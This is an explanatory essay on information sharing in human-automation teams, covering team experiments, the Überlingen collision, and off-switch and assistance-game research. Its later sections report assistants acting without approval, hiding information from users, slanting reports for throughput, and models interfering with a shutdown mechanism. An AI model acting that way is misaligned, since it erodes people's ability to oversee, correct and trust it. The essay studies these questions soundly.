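The agent's theory of mind did not significantly affect how well the teams performed, but it made people feel that they understood the agent better and that the agent understood them. In the NeoCITIES experiment, by contrast, teams whose members felt less mutual understanding performed better. Together, the two experiments are a good reason not to judge how well a team is working by how well its members feel understood.

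Two-way messaging lowered performance. Most participants found messages a burden, and many overlooked them because they were busy cooking. They learned what the agent was doing mainly by watching it, and believed it understood them when its movements fitted theirs. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research in which human-AI teams that communicated more had stronger shared mental models and performed better. The task may explain the difference. In a fast game where both players can see the whole kitchen, a message takes time and often repeats what is already visible. A message would be more useful to an operator who can't see why a controller is closing a valve.

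GPT-4o mini is also far weaker than current models, so a newer agent might infer people's intentions well enough to improve the team's results. But a busy person wouldn't necessarily be able to read or write messages any faster.

### Can a machine share a mental model at all?

One could object that the shared mental models these experiments test for can't exist. The NeoCITIES agent had a network trained to send vehicles where they would earn the most reward. Neither it nor a basic level loop has a model of its teammates that researchers could compare with a person's. On this view, a "shared" mental model is only a person's model of a machine, which may be accurate or inaccurate but is not shared.

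The usual reply is that teammates need compatible behaviour more than matching mental models. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists several requirements for a machine to count as a teammate, including interpredictability (each party can predict the other), common ground, and directability (one party can redirect the other's actions). It also describes a school of thought that treats a team's cognition as its communication and coordination, not just the overlap between what its members know. None of this requires the machine to have a mental model like a person's.

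The evidence from remote robots supports this reply fairly well. The improved switching software roughly halved the number of conflicts using only a head-angle estimate, a list of places and a formula for guessing which place the operator was approaching. It had nothing like a human understanding of search and rescue. The participants in the cooking game also judged the agent mostly by its actions.

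But prediction alone wouldn't have reduced the robot conflicts. The software also had a rule to leave an exploring operator in control. Without that rule, it could have correctly predicted that the operator was about to inspect a sign and taken over anyway. Predictions can even create a new problem if both parties act on them. If the separator's operator and its controller each predict that the other will correct a high level, neither may adjust the valve.

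Predictions based on habit are also likely to fail when they matter most. Someone who has watched a level controller for a year may have learned that it keeps the oil at half a metre. That prediction works until the transmitter starts to read too high. The controller then drains the vessel while appearing to hold the level steady. An operator can predict this if they know that the controller acts only on the transmitter's reading. They need an accurate model of the controller, including which observations it uses, but they don't need to share the controller's model.

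Researchers could measure how predictable any controller is, even a neural network that nobody can interpret. They would pause a simulation, ask the operator what the controller will do in the next minute, and then resume the simulation to check the answer. If the controller predicts people's actions, they could score those predictions in the same way. They should report results for normal running and faults separately, because an overall score can hide poor predictions during faults. If an operator is right 95% of the time in normal running but only 40% of the time during faults, and faults take up 1% of the test, the overall score is still about 94%.

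## How much should be shared, and when?

Reading a teammate's information takes time away from your own work. Two experiments for the US Air Force tested how much of that information busy people can use. Both used pairs of people with no automated controller, so they show how much a person can take in but not how a person and a controller would work together.

### Seeing a teammate's whole screen

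In *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, Bolstad and Endsley (1998) had 16 pairs defend a simulated air base. One player, the air commander, watched unidentified aircraft approach on a radar screen and chose which to shoot down. The other, the intelligence officer, used three sensors to identify each aircraft and sent the result to the commander. Pairs collected penalty points when enemy aircraft reached the base or collided with friendly ones.

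Every pair played five ten-minute rounds with their monitors side by side, so each player could see the other's whole screen, and five with a barrier between them. Half the pairs had the barrier first. Half also read each other's job instructions and agreed on a joint strategy before they started.

The pairs who had learned each other's jobs averaged 149.5 penalty points a round, compared with 217.7 for the other pairs. Their intelligence officers identified aircraft faster, which left the commanders more time to attack. But those other pairs weren't allowed to discuss strategy, so planning together may have helped as much as knowing the other job.

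The shared screens slowed the intelligence officers down at first. The officers were fastest when they had worked with the shared screens first and then worked with the barrier up. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because the pairs who had the shared screens in the second half had practised for just as long and were slower. Bolstad and Endsley think the officers spent time looking at the commander's screen, learned from it what the commander needed, and could then work without it.

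Pairs who began behind the barrier collected about 244 penalty points a round in the first half, while no other condition averaged more than 175. Those who began with neither the shared screens nor the other player's instructions never became very good, even after the barrier came down. This suggests training the separator's operator with all of the controller's values on the screen, then switching to a simpler display for regular work.

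The analysis of penalty points treated 158 rounds as independent even though they came from only 16 pairs, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

Bolstad and Endsley also made the sensors contradict each other for a third of the aircraft. The officers knew that sensor A was right 75% of the time and sensors B and C 50% each. They identified fewer than 60% of aircraft correctly when A was wrong or when B and C were both wrong. These two cases could look the same on the screen. If A reported an F-16 and the other two an F/A-18, the aircraft was sometimes one and sometimes the other. Officers would have been right about half the time whether they always believed A or always believed the other two, so the low scores aren't clear evidence of poor judgement.

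For another third of the aircraft, one or two sensors reported nothing, which did little harm. The officers acted as if the missing reports would have agreed with the others, and this happened to work in this task. The operator at Texas City treated his silent alarm in much the same way.

### A condensed display

*The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1999) reports a second experiment, with 18 pairs and a harder version of the game. The sensors were now on patrolling aircraft, and each sensor's reliability (75%, 50% or 25%) depended on its distance from the base. Only the commander's radar showed those distances, so the officer needed to get them from the commander. Each pair played with at most three, six or nine aircraft on the screen at once.

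Six of the pairs had no shared display and could only talk. Six could see each other's whole screen. The last six had a condensed display, which added to each player's own screen only the information from their partner's screen that their job required. The officer's version listed the aircraft in order of distance from the base and gave the current reliability of each sensor. The commander's version showed the sensor reports used for each identification.

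With three aircraft, the type of display made no significant difference. With six or nine, penalties were lowest with the condensed display and highest with the full one. Pairs with the full display also earned the fewest reward points overall.

The condensed display was clearly better than the full one, but hardly better than talking without a shared display. Its overall advantage over talking alone in penalty points was not statistically significant, and reward points were about the same. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against copying a teammate's whole screen than for using a condensed display. Players also had to look across at a neighbouring monitor to see the full display, whereas the condensed one was on their own screen, so some of the difference between the two may have come from the location of the information rather than the amount.

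Pairs with the full display appeared to work together most closely. Their commanders had asked about more than half of the aircraft the officers identified, compared with less than a fifth in the other two groups. These pairs still had the worst scores, so neither close coordination nor agreement is a substitute for measuring performance.

Showing the officers how reliable each sensor was did not make them use that information more. Officers with either shared display were more likely to side with the majority of sensors, while those who had to ask the commander about reliability used the information more. When the most reliable sensor contradicted the other two, officers across all the groups were split almost evenly between siding with it and siding with the other two.

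This split is understandable, because reliability figures alone don't settle the question. Suppose that a sensor with 50% reliability reports an F-16 and two with 25% reliability report an F/A-18, and that all 16 types of aircraft in the game are equally common. If a mistaken sensor is equally likely to name any of the 15 wrong types, two sensors will rarely make the same mistake. The odds of an F/A-18 against an F-16 are then

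(0.5/15 × 0.25 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.75/15 × 0.75/15) ≈ 1.7

so the officer should believe the majority. But if the sensors only ever confuse these two types with each other, the odds are

(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75) ≈ 0.11

and the officer should believe the single sensor, by nine to one. To choose well, the officer would also have to know what kinds of mistake the sensors make, which neither display showed.

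### The same picture or compatible ones?

Endsley's rule for shared displays is that teammates need the same information wherever their needs overlap, and only there. Endsley, Hansman and Farley (1998), in *Shared Situation Awareness in the Flight Deck-ATC System*, add that the overlap depends on who is in control. If an air traffic controller makes all the decisions about keeping aircraft apart, pilots can just follow instructions. If both make such decisions, both need the same information about the traffic. By this reasoning, an operator and an automated controller need shared information more if both can move the separator's valve than if only one can.

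Salmon, in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, argues for the rival view mentioned earlier, which he developed with Neville Stanton and others. He says people given the same information still see a situation differently because their goals, tasks and experience differ. He therefore recommends that designers aim for compatible awareness, in which everybody knows what their own job requires and passes information on when somebody else needs it. In his view, machines also hold part of a team's awareness. He gives the example of an automated vehicle that detected an obstacle in the road but did not alert its operator before the collision. The operator needed only a warning, not all the vehicle's sensor data.

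The two views often lead to the same design. *Shared Situation Awareness Between Human and Machine* (Thompson, 2016) describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco, in which a trainee captain let the aircraft get too slow because he believed the automatic throttle would add power. Endsley would say that the throttle's mode should have been part of the information the crew and the automation shared. Salmon would say that the automation should have alerted the crew at the right moment that it wasn't controlling the speed. Either way, the designer has to recognize that the crew needs this information and make sure they notice it.

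The air-defence experiments can't show which of the two views is right, because Bolstad and Endsley recorded points, times and messages but never stopped the game to ask the players what they thought was happening. The condensed display may have made the players' understanding of the situation more alike, or it may just have given each player the right facts for their own job.

A better test would give one set of teams a permanent display of everything that more than one member needs, and give a second set the same facts in separate messages, each sent only to the person who needs it, when they need it. The researchers would freeze the simulation to measure how similar and how accurate the members' pictures of the situation were. If Salmon is right, the second set should perform just as well with less similar pictures. If Endsley is right, teams with more similar pictures of the overlapping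 facts should do better, even when every message arrived on time.

The test should also include a problem that nobody planned for, because sending each fact to the right person requires someone to have worked out in advance who will need it. At the separator, a designer might arrange for the controller to report a drifting transmitter but not think of a change in the oil's density. An operator who sees more information might still notice something odd. But an error on a shared display can mislead everyone who uses it.

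### Volunteering and answering

Under either approach, somebody has to decide when to pass information on. Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Nancy Cooke studied this in experiments where people operated a simulated drone with a synthetic pilot, a piece of software. It gave its teammates information when they asked, but seldom volunteered any. People also need information they don't know to ask for, which may be one reason why teams with a synthetic member scored lower on coordinated awareness in the research described earlier.

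In Bolstad and Endsley's first experiment, the intelligence officers in five of the six highest-scoring pairs identified each aircraft as soon as it appeared and sent the answer without waiting for a request. This exhausted the officers and left the commanders with little to do. It was possible only because there were never more than six aircraft on the screen, and the researchers expected it to fail with more.

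People can also volunteer more useful help when they know what the other person is dealing with. Endsley, Hansman and Farley tested this with two pairs, each with an airline pilot and an air traffic controller. In half the runs, the pilot could see only the weather and the air traffic controller could see only the traffic. In the other half, both could see both. On four occasions with shared displays, one of them suggested a specific route change without being asked, which never happened when the displays weren't shared. The air traffic controllers also noticed all of the weather problems planned by the researchers when displays were shared, compared with half when they weren't.

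The pairs also spent slightly more time negotiating over routes when they shared information. Pilots want the best route for one flight, while air traffic controllers want the best flow for many, so the shared information gave both more to support their arguments. Endsley and colleagues stress that two pairs are far too few to show how common this is.

A larger experiment compared information that people had to look up with information that appeared automatically. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey had 24 teams of three students run a simulated rescue operation with uncrewed vehicles. Each student controlled three vehicles. When an unknown contact appeared on the map, someone had to send one vehicle to identify it and another to deliver aid or deal with a threat.

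Any student could take any job, so students often sent vehicles to the same place. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, one operator sent vehicles to four contacts that teammates had already taken, while nobody dealt with a fifth. The students could avoid this by typing messages or pressing a button to see everybody's vehicles, but both took time.

The researchers tried two additions to the screen. One shrank a contact's icon and turned it white once somebody had sent a vehicle there. The other listed the contacts that nobody had taken.

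| Display | Average time to deal with a contact | Chat messages | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 292 s | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| Icons | 277 s | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List | 262 s | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Both | 242 s | 5.0 | 45.9 |

The additions saved time, and most of the messages that disappeared were reports of what people were doing. The icons greatly reduced duplicated assignments and the list hardly did, yet teams were faster on average with the list, so avoiding duplication can't be the only reason they sped up. Participants said the list helped them spot contacts they had forgotten.

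Both additions told the students only whether somebody had taken a job. This is information about a teammate's actions, not an observation of the world, but it prevented many of their action conflicts. In the earlier separator example, the operator and the controller both close the valve by 10 percentage points to correct the same high level. A similar signal, such as a light showing that one of them is already making the correction, might be enough to stop the other.

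A controller that reports too much can be as unhelpful as one that reports nothing. If the separator's controller reported both level readings every minute, the operator would get 60 messages an hour, nearly all of them routine. Reporting only gaps above the three-standard-deviation limit described earlier would avoid this, but a slow drift would go unreported until the gap passed the limit.

### The collision over Überlingen

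On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried collision-avoidance systems, which detect nearby aircraft and coordinate with each other so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The table gives the sequence of events from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

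| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An air traffic controller in Karlsruhe receives an alert about the two aircraft and tries to phone Zurich, but can't get through. |
| 21:34:42 | The collision-avoidance systems warn both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | The systems tell the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Both crews descend. |
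| 21:35:03 | The air traffic controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the air traffic controller doesn't take in the message. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

The air traffic controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, and so would the systems' advice if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its system, and the controller couldn't know what advice the systems had given.

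He also lacked other information. He was working alone at two workstations and giving much of his attention to a late arrival at another airport. Nobody had told him that technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, which turned off the visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The air traffic controller in Karlsruhe had the information he needed and tried to give it to him, but maintenance had disconnected Zurich's main telephone system and the backup was faulty.

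The Tupolev's pilots, by contrast, had both instructions. The copilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and the captain in charge answered that air traffic control was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found that they hadn't considered that the other aircraft was probably receiving the opposite advice. Another display would not have provided the clear rule about which instruction to follow or the better understanding of the system that they needed.

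BFU's first recommendation, three months after the accident, was a rule that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. BFU's final report also recommended developing a way to send the system's advice to air traffic controllers automatically.

### Showing the advice to air traffic controllers

The *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study) Close-out Report* (2007) describes four years of research by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, into automatically sending air traffic controllers the advice that an aircraft's collision avoidance system gives its pilots. Air traffic controllers normally learn of this advice only when a pilot reports it by radio. In a mathematical model, the average delay was 30 seconds for aircraft at cruising height. With automatic transmission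 by radar, the air traffic controller would know within nine seconds in 95% of cases.

A nine-second delay in sending the advice to the air traffic controller might still have been too long at Überlingen. He first told the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before the advice was issued, so no display of it could have prevented that instruction. He repeated the instruction seven seconds after the advice, two seconds before the message would have reached him. The message would have arrived 27 seconds before the collision. The radar showed the Boeing descending 20 seconds before the collision, and the BFU doubted that he could have worked out a safe new instruction in the time left. But if he had seen the advice itself, he might only have needed to tell the Tupolev's crew to follow it.

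In EUROCONTROL's first experiment with the display, 30 working air traffic controllers watched recorded traffic, and most saw clear benefits (*RADE-1 Experimental Report*, 2009). They couldn't intervene in the recordings, so the experiment measured their opinions and not whether they would give fewer contradictory instructions.

EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) covers an interactive simulation with 12 air traffic controllers. It had 48 runs, half of them with the display. The air traffic controllers gave only two instructions that contradicted the system's advice, both in runs without the display. This is the right outcome to count, but two cases are too few to prove a benefit. If the display had no effect and the two instructions came in different runs picked at random, both would fall in the half without it about a quarter of the time:

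24/48 × 23/47 ≈ 0.24

The display helped air traffic controllers remember what had happened when a pilot's or air traffic controller's mistake had triggered the advice. It made no difference to memory when the cause was an aircraft climbing or descending quickly before levelling off. In those cases the advice usually doesn't take the aircraft off its planned path, so the air traffic controller has less use for it. Aircraft came too close the same number of times with and without the display, and the display had no clear effect on workload.

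The simulation report found no sign that the display drew air traffic controllers' attention away from other traffic. They answered unrelated requests from other pilots equally well with and without it. The close-out report is more cautious about the same experiment and says the controllers may have understood the emergency better at the expense of other aircraft.

A separate safety assessment predicted an overall benefit, but relied on experts' judgement instead of operational data. It also identified risks that would be hard to remove: false messages could undermine trust in the display, a pilot's radio report might contradict it, and the display might report advice that didn't require the aircraft to change course. Brooker's *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems* recommends making the information as simple as possible and preferably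 using a type of display that air traffic controllers already have. Bolstad and Endsley's better results with a condensed display give some support to this advice.

The organisations that would have had to use the display were not convinced. In 2006, one group of specialists said the benefits weren't clear to everybody, opposed introducing it early and asked EUROCONTROL to limit its spending. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position* (2014), later simulations in Germany confirmed that the display was feasible but produced no firm conclusion about its contribution to safety or the best procedure for using it. The simulators couldn't reproduce realistic advice, so the researchers collected no quantitative results.

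The hardest problem is responsibility. Under the international rules at the time of EUROCONTROL's simulation, an air traffic controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft from others once it left its assigned path to follow the system's advice. The display shows the advice but not whether the pilots are following it, so an air traffic controller may wrongly assume that they are and leave the aircraft alone. At Überlingen, the display would have shown "climb" for the Tupolev while it was descending. To notice the difference, the air traffic controller would have had to compare the advice with the aircraft's altitude on the radar, which updated only every few seconds.

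## Can sharing information make a controller defer less to people?

The collision-avoidance systems over Überlingen could only advise the pilots. A controller that can act by itself must either act at once or wait for a person's approval. Computer scientists study this choice with small mathematical games in which the controller, usually an AI assistant, tries to get the best result for the person. In these games, sharing more information never lowers the best result the two can achieve, but it can make an assistant that plays optimally wait for approval less often.

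### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. A person then either lets the waiting robot go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows exactly what that is.

Suppose the separator's controller is considering closing the inlet valve. It estimates a 60% chance that this would gain the operator 10 points and a 40% chance that it would lose the operator 10. The operator knows which of the two would happen.

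| Controller's choice | Closing helps (60%) | Closing harms (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the operator | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is best because the operator stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

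If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* on average, so it is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. If the controller were 95% sure that closing the valve would help, acting at once would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10*e*, so the controller should wait only if the operator is wrong less than 5% of the time. Information about the operator's preferences can therefore weaken the reason to wait by making the controller more confident. The paper's extreme example is that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

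Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later made the model of the person more general, allowing for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirmed that an assistant will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

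### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code to do it. Only the person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0.

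| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0, approving is worth an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person approves. The average result is

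(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average becomes

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75

The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the person would have refused without knowing what it was. No other pair of strategies does as well; never asking, for instance, gives at most 0.5. So the best assistant sometimes acts without approval, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

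Full sharing in either direction raises the average to 2, because the person and the assistant can then run the code only when it matches the system. But the two directions have opposite effects on deference. The assistant can always wait if it shows the person the type of code, and never needs to wait if the person tells it the version number, because whoever has both facts can make every decision. Garber and colleagues proved that this holds generally when one party has all the relevant information the other has.

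Partial improvements are less predictable. One variant of the game has three versions of the system and two types of code, again equally likely.

| Person's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. The person approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 6/6 = 1. If the person can see the full number, the best assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which the person approves on 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33, but the assistant now asks in only half the cases.

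In this example, the assistant asks less often when the person is better informed. Most people would probably expect the opposite, since a better-informed person seems more worth asking. The assistant could have kept asking every time and still gained something, because the person would then approve everything on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6, or 1.17. Asking less often adds another 0.17.

### More messages, fewer requests

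Garber and colleagues also let the two parties send each other messages before acting. Adding possible messages never lowers the best joint payoff, because the parties can ignore the extra ones and act as before. The same reasoning applies to the team with free communication described earlier. But adding a few possible messages can reduce how often the assistant asks.

In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, the code is one of three types, which only the assistant can see, and the computer is one of four types, which only the person can see. All 12 combinations are equally likely.

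| Person's computer | Code P | Code Q | Code R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

The assistant can attach a label to each request. The best strategy depends on how many different labels it has.

| Labels | Best strategy for the assistant | Cases in which it asks | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always ask | 100% | 5.00 |
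| Two | Run R at once, ask about P and Q with different labels | 67% | 6.58 |
| Three | Always ask, with a label for each type | 100% | 6.92 |

Without labels, the person approves only on computer 4, where all the code works. Two labels let the person tell P from Q, so they can also approve P on computer 1 and Q on computer 2. But no label is left for R. If R shared a label with P, the person would refuse it on computer 3 because it might be P, and would lose the 3 points R is worth there. Running R immediately is slightly better on average, even though it loses 2 points on computer 2.

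The paper's own version uses +2 in place of that +3, so with two labels, always asking does exactly as well as asking less often. Changing the value to +3 makes asking less often strictly better. Garber and colleagues also let P and Q be very rare, with larger payoffs to compensate, so that a second label can cut requests from every case to almost none.

A designer could still require the assistant to ask every time. With two labels, this would lower the average only from 6.58 to 6.50. In the file deletion game, where the assistant can't describe the code at all, the same rule lowers it from 1.75 to 1. Requiring approval is likely to lower the average less when the person can see what they are approving.

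### When a request doesn't work as a warning

If an assistant asks only in certain situations, its request tells a person something about the situation only if that person knows when the assistant asks. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows what can happen when the person doesn't know. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that the shelf is about to give way, but the operator on the floor can't see this. Grabbing the item is worth an average of 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't.

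The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the plan looks worthwhile:

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

If the robot asked, the operator would approve. Asking loses 100 points and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack will probably fall. If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, they would stop it. Asking would then be worthwhile even if the robot thought there was only a 50% chance that the operator would object, because the expected gain of 0.5 × 840 = 420 points is well above the 100 points lost by asking.

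Over repeated rounds, the operator could learn from accidents that the robot's plans are dangerous. The robot could also ask for approval even when the operator will give it, so that the operator takes the next request more seriously. Tong's preferred remedy is to design the system so that people can treat requests as credible warnings, for example by keeping requests rare.

This conflicts with a rule that the robot must always ask, because the operator could then learn nothing from a request alone. The robot would need to add a second signal, such as "damaged bracket", so that the operator could tell a warning from a routine request. The Waymo agents who had to confirm thousands of dark traffic lights had a similar problem, since a request for confirmation didn't show that a particular junction was unusual.

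Garber and colleagues also studied the case where the person draws no conclusions from the assistant's requests. Giving that person more information can lower the joint payoff. In one example, the payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when the person can distinguish three situations instead of two, because the person starts refusing some proposals that would have worked.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

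An assistant might therefore do better if the person sees less. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied when this is true of an assistant that shares the person's goals. They call an action "observation-interfering" if another action would have had the same effects but given the person more information. They found three possible reasons to take such an action.

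One reason an assistant might hide information is that it knows something the person doesn't and has no other way to pass it on. In the paper's example, a person who wants to install CUDA, a software package, lists the available versions. The assistant can see which versions will work with the person's other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. Suppose five are available and two will work. A person who picks one at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant hides the three that won't work, the person always succeeds.

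This seems to break a standard rule of decision theory, that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the assistant's whole policy. A person who knows that the assistant hides exactly the versions that won't work can infer from the shorter list which ones will, which they couldn't do from the full list. The policy therefore adds information, even though each act of hiding removes some. They proved that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

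The assistant also doesn't need to hide anything if it has no private information or can send the person messages freely. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so the researchers expect the problem to remain. A person who doesn't know about the filter would also wrongly conclude that the hidden versions don't exist.

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose somebody cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. If they have to choose between two ordinary machines, their choice reveals only which brand they prefer. An assistant could learn the more important preference by making one of the machines look like a graphics machine. It no longer has this reason to interfere if the person can state the preference directly, such as in a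 settings menu.

Human error provides the third reason. Here a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual states which is better and by how much, while a short summary states only which is better. In the model, the person picks the better setting with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the difference in value they expect. The average results are

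manual: ½ × (0.731 × 1 + 0.999 × 7) = 3.86

summary: 0.982 × 4 = 3.93

When the person learns from the manual that only one point is at stake, they become careless. The rule about the value of information doesn't apply here because it assumes that people use information without mistakes. The gain is less than 2% and depends on this particular formula for error, which the researchers did not test on people.

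Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products did nothing but harm. Hiding became more useful as the assistant had more private information. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for the person. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when something is hidden and let them override it.

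### When the goals differ

All of these assistants have the same goals as the person. If the two parties' goals differ, either may have a reason to slant its reports. Suppose the separator's operator reads the gauge glass and types in the level, and the controller uses that report to set the valve. A cautious operator wants the controller to act as if the level were 0.10 m higher than it is. The operator then has a reason to add 0.10 m if the controller takes each report literally, or 0.20 m if the controller subtracts 0.10 m to compensate.

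Garber and colleagues' model of costless messages comes from a 1982 analysis by the economists Crawford and Sobel, in which only vague reports remain believable. Suppose the level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 m, and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from the setting it prefers. The operator can then credibly report only whether the level is below or above 0.30 m. The controller assumes 0.15 m in the first case and 0.65 m in the second. At exactly 0.30 m, the operator would like it to assume 0.40 m, which is equally far from both. The operator prefers the lower assumption when the level is below 0.30 m and the higher one when it is above, and so has no reason to lie. If the operator wanted a margin of 0.25 m or more instead of 0.10 m, no report would be believable.

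A camera pointed at the gauge glass would avoid this problem, because the picture doesn't depend on what the operator prefers. If a controller's designers reward it for throughput, it also has an incentive to understate a level that would lead the operator to cut production. Seeing the transmitter's signal protects the operator better than reading the controller's summary of it.

Raw readings can still mislead if one party chooses which ones to send. An operator who wants the controller to assume a high level might send a photo of the gauge only when the level is high. A controller designed to allow for this would treat a missing photo as a sign that the level is low. The research on missing information described earlier suggests that people often fail to make this inference.

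Emmons and colleagues note, citing earlier work in economics, that more information can leave everyone worse off when interests compete. For example, two plant owners might agree to share the cost of a breakdown while neither knows whose pump will fail. If a sensor shows them both which pump will fail, the owner of the good pump no longer has a reason to agree, and both lose the protection they wanted.

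### From small games to real assistants

Garber and colleagues assume that the person is rational, that both parties know the payoffs, that they play only once and that asking carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the original off-switch result depends on this last assumption. In the valve example, waiting is worth 4 points more than acting at once, so a penalty of more than 4 points per request would make acting at once the better choice.

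Real assistants may also fail to find the best strategy. Garber and colleagues proved that deciding whether some pair of strategies can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

Newer models relax some of the assumptions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers a series of decisions and includes the off-switch game as a special case. Its assistant defers because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about the person's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds explicit shutdown instructions. Its goal is an assistant that neither blocks nor causes a shutdown and otherwise does its job well.

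Experiments with language models have so far addressed a simpler question, whether models accept being shut down. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In the paper's own experiment, a small model chose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented scenarios. The paper notes that choosing "KEEP" doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. Neither experiment shows how a model's deference changes when it and the person can share more information with each other.

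The most doubtful assumption is probably that the assistant has the right payoffs. In the file deletion game, suppose the modern code would also delete a file the person needs, so that running it on version 2.0 is worth −20, but the assistant's table still lists +5. If the person tells the assistant their version number and leaves the decisions to it, the assistant runs the code, and the average payoff is (3 − 20)/4 = −4.25. If the assistant instead shows the person the code and they spot the problem, they refuse, and the average is 3/4 = 0.75. The two directions of sharing were equally good when the payoffs were right, but a designer who isn't sure of the payoffs has a good reason to send the information to the person and leave the decision with them.
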